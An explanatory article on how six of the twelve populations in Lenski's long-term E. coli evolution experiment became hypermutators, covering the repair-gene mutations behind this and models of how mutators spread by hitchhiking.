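# Evolution of hypermutable lineages in long-term bacterial experiments

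## What is the long-term evolution experiment?

The long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) is a laboratory study of evolution in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The biologist Richard Lenski began it on 24 February 1988 at the University of California, Irvine, by putting nearly identical cells into twelve small flasks of sugar solution. Researchers have moved a sample from each flask into fresh solution almost every day since, and the populations have now gone through more than 82,000 generations. The original plan was for 2,000 generations, which seemed enough to call the experiment "long-term", as Lenski recalls in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*.

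One of Lenski's questions was how repeatable evolution is. All twelve populations had the same ancestor and have lived in the same conditions, so the differences between them are mostly due to chance in which mutations arose and in what order. One of the largest differences is in mutation rate. By generation 50,000, six of the twelve had become hypermutators, meaning that their cells carried an inherited defect that raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold, according to The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Changing Mutation Rates*.

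### The daily routine

Once a day, a researcher transfers 0.1 ml from each flask into 9.9 ml of fresh medium. The transferred cells grow until they run out of sugar, at about 500 million per flask, and then stop dividing until the next transfer. Because only 1 in 100 cells is transferred, the population must double about 6.6 times (log₂ 100) to return to its previous size. One day therefore counts as about 6.6 generations, and 75 days as about 500.

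The sugar is glucose, at a concentration that most microbiologists would consider low. Lenski chose it because sparse cultures build up few waste products. Where waste accumulates, one lineage can live on what another excretes, so a cell's success depends on which other cells share the flask, and fitness is hard to express as a single number. This largely worked, although some and perhaps most of the populations have shown such interactions at some point. The medium also contains citrate, which helps the cells obtain iron. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but one population evolved the ability to do so after about 31,000 generations.

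All twelve populations descend from the strain REL606. Each started from a single cell, so any mutation that later spread through a population arose in that population. Six flasks received REL606, which cannot feed on the sugar arabinose. The other six received REL607, a variant in which one mutation restores that ability. Biologists call the two types Ara− and Ara+ and number the populations Ara−1 to Ara−6 and Ara+1 to Ara+6. The flasks contain no arabinose, so the difference has no effect there, and Lenski confirmed before the start that the two types grew equally well in competition. On indicator agar, Ara− cells form red colonies and Ara+ cells form white ones. Researchers alternate between Ara− and Ara+ flasks during the transfers, so that if cells from one flask get into the next, they form colonies of the wrong colour.

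Every 500 generations, the researchers mix part of each culture with glycerol, which protects the cells so that they survive being frozen at −80 °C. A researcher can thaw bacteria from the 1990s and grow them next to their descendants, on the same day and in the same medium. The frozen samples also serve as backups. According to the Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*, when the experiment reached 80,000 generations in August 2024, Ara−3 was 2,500 generations behind the others and Ara+6 was 500 behind because of past contamination.

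That laboratory belongs to Jeffrey Barrick, who runs the experiment today. Lenski moved the flasks to Michigan State University in the early 1990s and passed them in 2022 to Barrick, a former postdoctoral researcher in his group who was then at the University of Texas at Austin. They returned when Barrick took a post at Michigan State, as Mauger (2025) reports in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*. Barrick's group restarted the count at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025 and froze the 82,500-generation samples that November, according to The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025). At 6.6 generations a day, an uninterrupted run since then would put the flasks near 85,000 generations in December 2026. The experiment has paused before, for six months in 2020 during the pandemic, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*.

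### Mutations and how they spread

The ancestor's genome is about 4.6 million base pairs long. A mutation is any change in that sequence that a cell passes on to its descendants. The simplest kind is a point mutation, which swaps one base pair for another. Other kinds delete, insert or rearrange longer stretches. A beneficial mutation makes its carriers grow faster than their competitors, a harmful one makes them grow more slowly, and a neutral one makes no difference. These labels depend on the environment as well as the mutation. For example, losing the ability to use arabinose is neutral in a flask without arabinose, but would be fatal if arabinose were the only food.

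Synonymous mutations are point mutations that change a gene without changing the protein it encodes, and they are neutral almost anywhere they occur. They are possible because cells read genes in groups of three base pairs, each of which specifies one amino acid, and several different groups can specify the same amino acid. Natural selection has almost nothing to act on, so synonymous mutations accumulate at close to the rate at which they occur, and their number can be used as a clock to measure elapsed time.

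A lineage (an ancestor and its descendants) with a beneficial mutation, by contrast, takes up a larger share of the flask each day, unless the pipette happens to leave its first few members behind. If the lineage replaces the rest of the population, biologists call the event a selective sweep. A mutation has reached fixation when every cell in the population carries it. Lenski's group estimated from early fitness measurements that each population went through three or four sweeps in its first 2,000 generations.

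The bacteria in the LTEE reproduce by splitting in two, and each daughter cell inherits its mother's whole genome, plus any new copying errors. Their ancestor had no plasmids (small rings of DNA that can move between cells) and no working viruses in its chromosome, and genome sequences show no sign of gene exchange, even between lineages that shared a flask for many thousands of generations. When a beneficial mutation sweeps through the population, every other mutation in the same genome, including harmful ones, therefore becomes fixed with it, a process biologists call hitchhiking. In a sexual species, recombination reshuffles the genes of two parents and can separate a beneficial mutation from a harmful neighbour.

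In 2024, population Ara+3 provided a clear example of a mutation spreading without being beneficial itself. The population's colonies should be white, but about one in a hundred was red at generation 80,000, about half were red at 80,500, and all 54 on the plate were red at 80,767. Alexa Morton, the laboratory manager, suspected contamination, but sequencing of a red and a white colony from generation 80,500 showed that both belonged to Ara+3. The red cells carried an exact reversal of the mutation that had distinguished REL607 from REL606. Because the reversal does nothing for a cell in an LTEE flask, Morton reasoned in a post for The Long-Term Evolution Experiment that it must have shared a genome with one or more beneficial mutations, which Morton had not yet identified.

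Whole-genome inheritance also means that two cells with different beneficial mutations cannot combine them. Their lineages compete instead, and one mutation may be lost even though it is beneficial. This competition, called clonal interference, is partly why sweeps in the LTEE are often slow and untidy. Mauger recounts that branches with different mutations often coexisted for long periods, although Lenski had assumed that each beneficial mutation would drive its competitors extinct.

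### How researchers measure fitness

Fitness in the LTEE means growth rate in direct competition. To measure it, a researcher thaws an evolved sample and an ancestor of the opposite colour type, grows each separately in the LTEE medium for at least a day, and then mixes them. A drop of the mixture on indicator agar gives the starting numbers of red and white colonies. The mixture then goes through one or more ordinary LTEE days, and a second plate gives the final numbers. With *E* for the count of evolved cells and *A* for the count of ancestors, both corrected for dilution, relative fitness is

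*w* = ln(*E*ₑₙₔ / *E*ₛₜₐᵣₜ) / ln(*A*ₑₙₔ / *A*ₛₜₐᵣₜ)

A *w* of 1 means that the ancestral and evolved cells grow equally fast. If *w* is 1.7 and the mixture starts out half and half, the whole mixture grows a hundredfold in a day, but the ancestors multiply about 21-fold and the evolved cells about 179-fold. By the next day, nearly nine in ten cells are evolved.

Researchers grow the two strains in the same flask rather than separate ones so that a badly rinsed glass or a slightly warm incubator affects both equally. The competition also covers every phase of the daily cycle, from the lag before growth starts to the hours after the sugar runs out. The Barrick Lab's *Co-culture Competition Assays* estimates that with twelve replicates over three days, researchers can measure the relative fitness of two closely matched strains to within about 1%.

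The method becomes noisy when the evolved cells are much fitter than the ancestor, because few ancestral colonies remain to count. For late generations, researchers therefore often use an evolved strain as the reference. Ara−3 has dropped out of the standard assay because it feeds on citrate, and Ara−2 and Ara+6 have dropped out because they no longer form colonies that can be counted reliably. All three are hypermutators, so their absence affects any comparison between hypermutators and the other populations. The ratio of growth rates is also only one of several ways to express fitness. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, found that commonly used measures give different results, which may alter the conclusions of a competition experiment.

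### Gains that shrink but keep coming

After 50,000 generations the average population grew about 70% faster than the ancestor in competition. Most of that gain came in the first 10,000 generations. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) gives a curve fitted to the first 50,000 generations, *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095, where *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is time in generations. On this curve fitness is about 1.46 at generation 10,000, 1.66 at 40,000 and 1.70 at 50,000.

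A curve of this form, a power law, rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. A hyperbola fits the early data nearly as well but levels off at a fitness of about 1.70. Because the two curves make different predictions for later generations, Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 of the nine populations that could still take part. The hyperbola predicted a further gain of 1.3% over those 20,000 generations, and the power law predicted 3.9%. The measured gain was 5.1%, and fitness rose in all nine populations. No experiment can rule out an upper limit, but if there is one, the bacteria were not yet close to it.

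The bacteria have not run out of improvements, but the gains shrink because the same beneficial mutation tends to increase fitness less in a cell that is already fit. Geneticists call this diminishing-returns epistasis (epistasis is when the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present). In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) built diminishing returns and clonal interference into a mathematical model of a large asexual population, and the model produced a power law like the one observed in the experiment.

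### How researchers measure a mutation rate

Mutations are rare and most leave no visible trace, so nobody can watch a few cells and count. The classic way round this is the fluctuation test, which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück devised in 1943. In the version that Lenski and colleagues used, 24 small cultures each start from a few hundred cells and grow for a day, after which a third of each culture goes onto agar with an antibiotic. Only cells with a resistance mutation form colonies there. Because mutations arise at random, some cultures will by luck contain none. If the tested cells of a culture underwent *m* such mutations on average, the chance of zero is e^−*m*, so the share of empty plates, *p*₀, reveals *m*, and division by the number of cells tested, *N*, gives the rate:

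*μ* = −ln(*p*₀) / *N*

If 12 of the 24 plates stay empty and each received 100 million cells, the rate is 0.69 divided by 100 million, or about seven resistance mutations per billion cells per generation.

The test is good for comparing strains, since hypermutators are easy to spot. It is less useful for estimating the mutation rate per base pair, because that requires knowing how many different changes to the genome produce resistance. To estimate that rate, Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, used the accumulation of neutral mutations as a clock. They sequenced 19 genomes from eight populations, all sampled before any rise in mutation rate, and counted the synonymous changes. They excluded other mutations because selection had clearly favoured many of them. One genome from each population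 gave a total of 25 synonymous mutations over a combined 300,000 generations, at about 941,000 sites where such a mutation could occur. The estimated rate is therefore 25 / (300,000 × 941,000), or about 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ per base pair per generation.

The fuller analysis, with all 19 genomes, gave the same figure, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 14 × 10⁻¹¹. The interval is wide because the 19 genomes held only 35 independent synonymous mutations. Drake (2012), in *Contrasting Mutation Rates from Specific-Locus and Long-Term Mutation-Accumulation Procedures*, noted that genome sequencing usually reduces sample size, whatever breadth it may add. Still, earlier estimates for *E. coli* had differed by more than a factor of ten, and the new one fell between them.

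The ancestor makes about one point mutation per 10 billion base pairs copied. Its genome has roughly five million base pairs, so this comes to about 0.0005 mutations per genome per generation, or one new mutation in every 2,000 cells. Each population goes through several hundred million cell divisions a day, which produce a few hundred thousand new point mutations between transfers. Each transfer then discards 99 in 100 of them.

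A hundredfold increase brings the point mutation rate to about 0.05 per genome per generation, so about 95 of every 100 offspring of a hypermutator still carry no new point mutation. Along a single line of descent, a point mutation arises about once every 2,000 generations (ten months of daily transfers) at the ancestral rate, compared with once every 20 generations (three days) in a hypermutator.

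## Which populations became hypermutable, and what changed in their cells?

Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski (1997) described the first hypermutators of the LTEE in *Evolution of High Mutation Rates in Experimental Populations of E. coli*. By generation 10,000, three of the twelve populations had mutation rates far above the ancestor's. Microbiologists already knew of strains with broken DNA repair, but in earlier experiments researchers had usually added such strains to a culture to see how they would fare. In the LTEE, hypermutators arose on their own and took over populations that faced no antibiotic or other acute threat.

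In the lecture *Evolving Evolvability*, Sniegowski (2017) dated the increases in mutation rate to generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. The three populations were Ara−2, Ara+3 and Ara−4. Ara+6 had also become hypermutable by generation 20,000, and Ara−1 and Ara−3 by generation 50,000, bringing the total to six. These last two had kept ordinary mutation rates for a long time. In Ara−1, DNA repair still worked at generation 20,000, according to *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*. The other six populations kept low point mutation rates through at least 60,000 generations, although three of them have unusually active mobile DNA.

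### Finding the responsible mutations

The first screens measured mutation rates, and later researchers could look for the broken genes. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, used DNA sequences from whole-population samples taken every 500 generations. Each sample mixes DNA from many cells, so the share of DNA fragments with a given mutation is roughly the share of cells that carry it. They checked whether the rise of a mutation in any known repair gene coincided with a change in the number and type of new mutations elsewhere in the genome. The table gives the mutation that best accounts for the raised rate in each population, in order of appearance.

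| Population | Gene | Repair pathway | First appearance (generation) | Change in the gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ara−2 | *mutL* | Mismatch repair | 2,250 | One copy added to a six-letter repeat |
| Ara+3 | *mutS* | Mismatch repair | 2,750 | One G inserted |
| Ara+6 | *mutT* | Oxidative damage repair | 4,750 | One C lost from a run of six |
| Ara−4 | *mutL* | Mismatch repair | 7,250 | One copy lost from the same six-letter repeat |
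| Ara−1 | *mutT* | Oxidative damage repair | 26,250 | One C added to the same run of six |
| Ara−3 | *mutS* | Mismatch repair | 34,750 | A stop signal partway through the gene |

Each of these dates is the midpoint between two frozen samples, so their 250-generation difference from Sniegowski's dates for Ara−2 and Ara+3 is not very meaningful. In Ara−4 the gap is 1,250 generations. Such a gap is expected because a fluctuation test starts from a few cells and shows a raised mutation rate only if those cells are hypermutators. If hypermutators make up 5% of a population, testing a single cell will miss them 19 times out of 20, but sequencing a mixed sample can reveal the mutation while it is still rare.

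Ara+6 has the most complicated history. Its *mutT* mutation appears at generation 4,750, but the 1997 study did not include the population among the three it identified, probably because the mutants were not yet common enough. The sequences also revealed a second hypermutable lineage in the same flask. It had a broken *mutS* gene by about generation 1,250, stayed rare, and died out by generation 20,000. Across the whole population, the rate of small insertions and deletions rose and then fell. After separating the two lineages, Maddamsetti and Grant concluded that the rate fell because the *mutS* lineage went extinct, not because a repair gene recovered, since the point mutations typical of a *mutS* defect disappeared at the same time.

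The evidence is strongest for the two *mutL* mutations. Sniegowski reported that allele replacement experiments, which swap one version of a gene for another without changing the rest of the genome, confirmed that these mutations cause the high mutation rates in Ara−2 and Ara−4. For the other four populations, the evidence is timing and the type of mutation that accumulates, and Maddamsetti and Grant call the mutations "putative" causes. Some caution is warranted because a mutation in a repair gene need not break it. Ara−2 acquired a change in *mutT* around generation 13,750 but never showed the mutations that a *mutT* defect produces. Losing any of these genes is clearly enough to make a hypermutator, though. *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* reports that deleting *mutS*, *mutL* and *mutT* from another *E. coli* strain raised its mutation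 rate.

### When mismatch repair fails

A cell copies its DNA accurately by correcting errors in stages, for which Sniegowski gave round figures. DNA polymerase, the enzyme that builds the new strand, inserts a wrong letter about once in every 100,000. Its proofreading lowers the error rate to about one in 10 million, and repair after copying lowers it to about one in a billion. (The LTEE's ancestor has an error rate roughly ten times lower than that.) The last stage therefore removes about 99 of every 100 remaining errors, so a cell without it should mutate about a hundred times as often, and researchers found that it does.

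Most of that last stage is mismatch repair, which works as follows:

1. The protein MutS binds to a spot where the letters on the two strands do not pair properly.
2. MutL attaches to MutS and, using the cell's energy carrier ATP, activates a third protein, MutH.
3. MutH cuts the new strand, which for a short time after copying lacks the methyl groups that the old strand carries.
4. Other enzymes strip the new strand back past the error, and a polymerase fills the gap with the correct letters.

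If MutS or MutL does not work, the mismatch remains when the cell next copies its DNA. The most common errors to get past proofreading pair G with T or A with C, because these pairs are closest in shape to correct ones. Suppose a T has ended up opposite a G, where a C should be. When the strands separate, the one with G receives a new C and is back to normal. The one with T receives an A, and the cell that inherits it passes on a T–A pair in place of the C–G pair to all its descendants. Geneticists call this kind of change a transition, in which one of the two larger letters (A and G) replaces the other and, on the opposite strand, one of the two smaller letters (C and T) does the same. Transitions dominate the point mutations in Ara−2, Ara−3, Ara−4 and Ara+3, the four populations in which mismatch repair failed.

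Mismatch repair also removes small loops, which form when the polymerase slips on a repetitive stretch and leaves one strand with a few extra letters. Without repair, each loop becomes a small insertion or deletion. These mutations are often more damaging than point mutations, because adding or removing one letter shifts every three-letter group after it, so the rest of the protein is wrong. Maddamsetti and Grant found a raised rate of small insertions and deletions in all five populations that had a mismatch repair defect at some point, including Ara+6 with its rare *mutS* lineage. The rate was not raised in Ara−1, where only the *mutT* pathway failed.

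### When the cell stops destroying a damaged building block

DNA polymerase builds new strands from loose building blocks, one type for each DNA letter. Normal metabolism produces reactive forms of oxygen that sometimes damage the G building block. The damaged version, 8-oxo-dGTP, can cause mutations because it pairs with A almost as readily as with C. The MutT protein breaks it down before the polymerase can use it.

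In a cell without working MutT, the polymerase sometimes places a damaged G opposite an A. When the DNA is next copied, the damaged G usually pairs with a C. That C pairs with an ordinary G in the following round, so the original A–T pair has become a C–G pair. This is a transversion, a change in which a larger base replaces a smaller one or the reverse. A *mutT* defect produces this transversion almost exclusively, so it leaves a recognisable pattern of mutations in the genome. Ara−1 and Ara+6 both have this pattern. The defect does not raise the rate of insertions and deletions, because it does not affect slipping.

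Mutations in *uvrA* or *uvrC*, genes for another repair system, may have helped *mutT* mutations spread. In Ara−1, Ara+6 and Ara−2, the mutated *mutT* gene rose to high frequency in cells that had one of these *uvr* mutations. Earlier work had found that *E. coli* lacking both *mutT* and *uvrA* mutates much less than *E. coli* lacking only *mutT*, at least in the presence of hydrogen peroxide. Maddamsetti and Grant therefore suggested that the *uvr* mutations reduced the effect of the *mutT* defect. Their hypothesis rests on three cases, and the one in Ara−2 may be a coincidence because its *mutT* change seems to have no effect on mutation.

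### A repair gene that switches off and on

Ara−2 and Ara−4 lost mismatch repair through changes to the same repeat in the *mutL* gene. The ancestor has three consecutive copies of a six-base sequence there. (Papers write this sequence as CTGGCG, GCTGGC or TGGCGC, depending on which base is counted as the first.) Ara−2 gained a fourth copy, and Ara−4 lost one.

Such changes occur when the DNA strands slip during copying. As the polymerase copies the repeat, the new strand can come loose and reattach one unit too far forward or back. Because the units are identical, the bases still pair correctly and the polymerase continues, leaving the new strand with one unit more or one fewer.

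Six letters make two complete groups of three, so the rest of the gene is still read in the same groups. The protein gains or loses one pair of amino acids, leucine and alanine, in a flexible lid over the pocket where MutL binds ATP. *Characterization of the defects in the ATP lid of E. coli MutL* (2013) reports tests of MutL proteins made with one pair more or one pair fewer. The altered proteins kept their structure and could still bind DNA and MutS, but they bound ATP very poorly, so they could not carry out repair.

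The same slipping can restore the gene. In a large asexual population, a fixed mutation is usually permanent because single-letter changes rarely reverse exactly, but repeats change length far more often. In Ara−2, the number of new mutations rose and fell with the share of cells with the altered repeat. The version with three copies reached fixation around generation 42,250, returning the mutation rate close to the ancestor's.

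This switch also occurs outside the LTEE. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes another evolution experiment with *E. coli*, in which *mutL* lost one of the three copies independently in two populations. Researchers detected the deletion after 99 generations in one and 59 in the other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Multiple genetic switches spontaneously modulating bacterial mutability*, observed the reverse change in *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*. They started with a strain that had two copies and transferred it to fresh, rich medium every 12 hours. By day 30, about half the cells had three copies again.

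Chen and colleagues also "locked" the repeat in the working state by changing a few letters so that the three copies were no longer identical but still encoded the same amino acids, which makes slipping much less likely. This lowered the mutation rate, and undoing the change restored the normal rate. They concluded that part of the mutation rate of an ordinary culture comes from rare cells in which the gene happens to be switched off. The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Locking any one of several other repeats in *mutL* and *mutS* lowered the rate four- to sevenfold, so each would have to be responsible for at least three-quarters of all mutations, and together they would account for more than 100%. The experiment supports the view that the repeats affect the mutation rate, but not this account of how much each one contributes.

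Repeats also help explain why the same defects recur. The two *mutT* mutations in the table added or removed a C in the same run of six Cs. The rare *mutS* lineage in Ara+6 had the same extra G, at the same position, as the *mutS* gene of Ara+3. Counting the Ara+6 insertion along with the six mutations in the table, six of the seven occurred at just three places in the genome.

### The count across all twelve populations

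For *Tempo and Mode of Genome Evolution in a 50,000-Generation Experiment*, Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues (2016) sequenced 264 genomes, two from each LTEE population at each of 11 time points between generations 500 and 50,000. The six hypermutable populations had 96.5% of the 14,572 point mutations in these genomes. The other six had about 510, or about 85 per population.

The ratio is about 28 to 1, well below the hundredfold difference in mutation rate, partly because Ara−1 and Ara−3 spent more than half of the 50,000 generations at the ancestral rate. Also, many of the point mutations in the other six populations spread because they were beneficial, and the number of beneficial mutations that reach fixation does not rise in proportion to the mutation rate.

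The mutations are not spread evenly over the genome either. In Ara+3 their density rises and falls in a wave on both sides of the point where the cell starts copying its circular chromosome, and the densest stretches have about three times as many as the sparsest. The other populations with failed mismatch repair show this pattern only weakly, and those with a *mutT* defect do not show it at all. Maddamsetti and Grant suspected a link with three genes that affect how tightly the cell coils its DNA, *topA*, *fis* and *dusB*. Ten of the twelve populations acquired mutations that altered these genes within 10,000 generations, but Ara+3 never did, despite 4,368 mutations of the relevant kinds elsewhere. If mutations fell at random, the chance of missing all three genes would be

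*P* = (1 − *t*/*g*)ⁿ

where *t* is the combined length of the genes (3,861 base pairs), *g* is the length of the genome (4,629,812) and *n* is the number of mutations. This gives about 2.6%. The result remained statistically significant when they allowed for the wave, but whether DNA coiling actually causes the wave is something only an experiment could settle.

Most of the mutations in the hypermutable populations probably had little effect on growth and instead spread by hitchhiking with beneficial mutations. Maddamsetti and Grant think the repair defects themselves most likely reached fixation in the same way.

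## How does a costly mutation-rate defect take over a population?

Most hypermutators that arise in the LTEE die out because their extra mutations do more harm than good, so cells with working DNA repair slowly outcompete them. A few take over by hitchhiking with a beneficial mutation that they produced themselves. Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski proposed this explanation in 1997, and Lenski later did the calculation in a post for The Long-Term Evolution Experiment. It uses how often repair genes break, how much a broken one reduces the fitness of the cell's descendants, and how much it raises the mutation rate.

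### The cost of a broken repair gene

Many of a hypermutator's extra mutations are neutral in the flasks of the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE). Lenski estimates that the rest together lower its fitness by about 1%, which implies that about one in five of its point mutations is harmful, or 0.01 of 0.05 per genome per generation.

In the long run, the growth lost to harmful mutations is about equal to the rate at which they arise. Suppose they arise at a rate *U* per genome per generation and each slows growth by a fraction *s*. Selection removes carriers at the rate *s*, so a mutation lasts about 1/*s* generations and an average cell carries *U*/*s* of them. Each reduces growth by *s*, so the total loss is (*U*/*s*) × *s* = *U*. A mild mutation does less damage per generation than a severe one but lasts longer, and the two effects cancel. *Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?* gives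 the exact expression for this loss, the genetic load, as 1 − e^−*U*, which is 0.995% for *U* = 0.01. Normal cells have a *U* of about 0.0001 on the same assumptions, so their load is only 0.01%.

The 1% figure is an estimate, and the true loss of fitness could easily be twice as large. Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011), in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, cite an estimate of 0.0002 harmful mutations per genome per generation for normal *E. coli*. A hundredfold increase would then reduce fitness by 2%. Lenski's calculation also covers only point mutations, not the small insertions and deletions that cells without mismatch repair accumulate.

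The best direct evidence that the cost comes from harmful mutations is from baker's yeast. Galeota-Sprung (2020), in *The Evolution of Genetic Systems*, found that yeast without mismatch repair had a disadvantage of more than 2% in competition with normal yeast. When many individual cells' descendants were measured, most grew normally and a minority grew much more slowly. Galeota-Sprung also watched thousands of single cells bud to estimate how often a new mutation killed the offspring. The slow growth and the deaths together accounted for the whole disadvantage.

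### How many mutators are there at any time?

Although selection keeps removing mutators, new ones keep appearing. About a dozen large genes can produce a mutator when they break, and Lenski estimates that one of them does so in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million cells per generation. The share of mutators settles at the level where gains equal losses, which biologists call mutation-selection balance. If new mutators arise at a rate *f* and have a cost *c*, a share *x* of mutators loses about *cx* per generation, so at balance

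*x* = *f* / *c*

With *c* = 0.01, this gives a mutator frequency between 0.01% and 0.1%. At 0.05%, the value Lenski uses as an illustration, a full LTEE flask of 500 million cells contains 250,000 mutators, of which about 2,500 are carried over in the daily transfer.

Jain and Nagar (2012), in *Fixation of mutators in asexual populations*, derived the same ratio for populations in which every mutation is harmful. The ratio holds when a typical harmful mutation reduces fitness by much more than the mutator's total load. If each harmful mutation reduced fitness by only 0.1%, their formula would give about four times as many mutators, because selection removes carriers of milder mutations more slowly.

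### Producing the next winner

Each mutator is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next beneficial mutation that sweeps through the population. If mutators make up a share *x*, their chance of producing it as a group is

*P* = 100*x* / (100*x* + 1 − *x*)

For *x* = 0.05%, *P* is about 5%, so normal cells win about 19 sweeps out of 20. Each of those sweeps clears the existing mutators from the flask, but new ones build up to about 95% of the balance level within 300 generations. The early sweeps in the LTEE came roughly 500 generations apart, so the mutators had time to recover.

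The chance that normal cells win 14 sweeps in a row is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so the odds are about even that a mutator wins at least one. This matches the six hypermutable populations out of twelve. By the same calculation, the first three cases, all found by generation 10,000, would correspond to about six sweeps, which is plausible for populations that went through three or four in their first 2,000 generations.

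However, twelve populations are too few to confirm a figure of 5%. Six takeovers in twelve populations are consistent with an underlying chance of about 21% to 79% per population, or about 2% to 10% per sweep if each population had 14 sweeps. The result also depends heavily on how often repair genes break, as the table shows for a defect that lowers fitness by 1% and raises the mutation rate a hundredfold.

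| New mutators per cell per generation | Share of mutators at balance | Chance of producing the next winner | Sweeps needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% | about 7 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.05% | 5% | about 14 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1% | about 70 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | about 700 |

Jain and Nagar cite estimates for *E. coli* of between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Even at the upper end, 14 sweeps would produce only one or two hypermutable populations out of twelve. The repair genes of the LTEE's ancestor may break more often than these estimates suggest, since most of the known defects arose at a few error-prone repeats. Alternatively, the formula may underestimate the mutators' chances.

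The same formula explains why hypermutators are so hard to remove and why, as Lenski puts it, a hypermutator only needs to get lucky once. At 1% of the population, mutators have an even chance of producing the next winner, because their hundredfold higher mutation rate makes up for being 99 times rarer. At 50%, the odds are 100 to 1 in their favour. When normal cells make up only 0.05% of the population, their chance of producing the next winner is about 1 in 200,000.

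This advantage depends on a supply of beneficial mutations large enough to outweigh the cost. In *Role of mutator alleles in adaptive evolution* (1997), Taddei, Radman and colleagues simulated bacteria adapting to a new environment and found that mutators spread by hitchhiking. The simulation combined measured values for *E. coli* with more arbitrary assumptions, and Kessler and Levine objected in *Mutator Dynamics on a Smooth Evolutionary Landscape* that this made it hard to tell which details mattered. In their simpler model, mutators had an advantage while a population was far from its maximum fitness and a disadvantage once it came close. Because fitness gains in the LTEE were slowing, they inferred that the bacteria were near that point and predicted that no more populations would become hypermutable, but three more did. The populations still had plenty of room to improve, so Kessler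 and Levine had probably overestimated how close they were to the maximum, and the general argument may still be sound.

### The cost arrives late

A newly broken repair gene does not immediately slow its carrier. The cell starts with the same genome as its neighbours apart from one defect, and its descendants pick up harmful mutations one at a time. If each harmful mutation costs *s*, the mutator's disadvantage after *t* generations is about

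*U* × (1 − e^−*st*)

With *U* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.01, the disadvantage is about 0.1% after ten generations and 0.63% after 100 generations, or 15 days in the LTEE. By then, the lineage is on average about 69% of the size it would have been without the disadvantage. If the disadvantage had been the full 1% from the start, that figure would be 37%.

By contrast, a beneficial mutation speeds up growth as soon as the cell uses it. Gerrish notes in the University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution* that selection responds to the immediate gain of a mutator that has acquired a beneficial mutation, while the load builds up later. Even the full load would not stop a strong sweep. If the beneficial mutation speeds up growth by 10%, a load of 1% takes away only a tenth of that advantage.

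Galeota-Sprung founded a population of repair-deficient yeast from a single cell and observed the load building up by measuring how fast many of its descendants grew at several later times. The delay depends on what the new mutations do. Lethal mutations reduce the mutator's fitness from the first generation, because the affected offspring never grow. In the yeast competitions of Raynes and colleagues, mutators with one copy of each chromosome had a 2.4% disadvantage almost at once, while those with two copies had no detectable disadvantage. The researchers suggested that a second, intact copy of each gene hid the effects of the worst mutations. *E. coli* has only one chromosome, so the size of the delay in the LTEE depends on how many of its harmful mutations are severe.

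### Does a mutator have to be common first?

In the best-known early test, Chao and Cox (1983, *Competition between high and low mutating strains of Escherichia coli*) mixed a *mutT* mutator with an otherwise identical normal strain in various proportions. The mutators won only when they started above a certain frequency. Many biologists concluded that rare mutators are at a disadvantage because they are too few to produce a beneficial mutation before the normal strain does.

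Raynes and Weinreich (2019), in *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, showed that this conclusion does not follow. They simulated populations of 10 million cells in which mutators had 100 times the normal mutation rate. Harmful mutations occurred at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per genome and beneficial ones at 1 in a million, and each changed fitness by 10%. Single runs showed the same sharp threshold as the experiment. But averaged over at least 100,000 runs for each starting frequency, mutators increased from every one, including a single cell.

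A single mutator in these simulations had a 0.056% chance of taking over, 5,600 times the chance of a neutral mutation. Each additional mutator had the same chance, so *n* mutators succeeded with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00056)ⁿ. This is 5% for 100 mutators, 43% for 1,000 and over 99% for 10,000. An experimenter with only a few flasks at each frequency will therefore see mutators lose almost every time at the lowest frequencies and win almost every time at the highest. Lenski's even chance at 1% is compatible with this because it describes the mutators as a group, and each mutator is no more likely to succeed when others are present.

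With 10,000 mutators among 10 million cells, the race formula gives the mutators a 9% chance of producing the next winner, far below their simulated chance of eventually taking over. Wylie, Ghim and colleagues (2008), in *The Fixation Probability of Rare Mutators in Finite Asexual Populations*, had already found that the formula usually disagreed with their simulations, because beneficial mutations in normal cells harmed the mutators much less than expected. This is partly because a beneficial mutation with a 10% advantage needs roughly 140 generations to sweep through 10 million cells, during which the mutators can still acquire one of their own. Wylie and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand the discrepancy.

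The LTEE does not fit the more optimistic figure either. If its mutators had the same chances as the simulated ones, they would usually take over after reaching a share of 0.05%, and all twelve populations should have become hypermutable early on. But six still had low point mutation rates after 60,000 generations. The simulated populations probably had more strong beneficial mutations available than the real ones. Lenski's 5% gives about the right number of takeovers, but part of that agreement may be luck.

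### Ruling out chance and direct benefit

Sniegowski listed three possible explanations for the rise of mutators in the LTEE: hitchhiking, random drift and direct selection for the defect itself.

Drift is far too slow to explain how a mutator takes over. In a population of *N* cells, a neutral mutation that fixes by chance takes on the order of *N* generations, which would be millions of generations in the LTEE. A mutator also has to overcome the harm from its extra deleterious mutations. Jain and Nagar calculated how long drift alone would need if new mutators kept arising and no beneficial mutations existed. With 5 million cells and a fitness disadvantage of 1%, their formula gives a waiting time that includes a factor of e^100,000.

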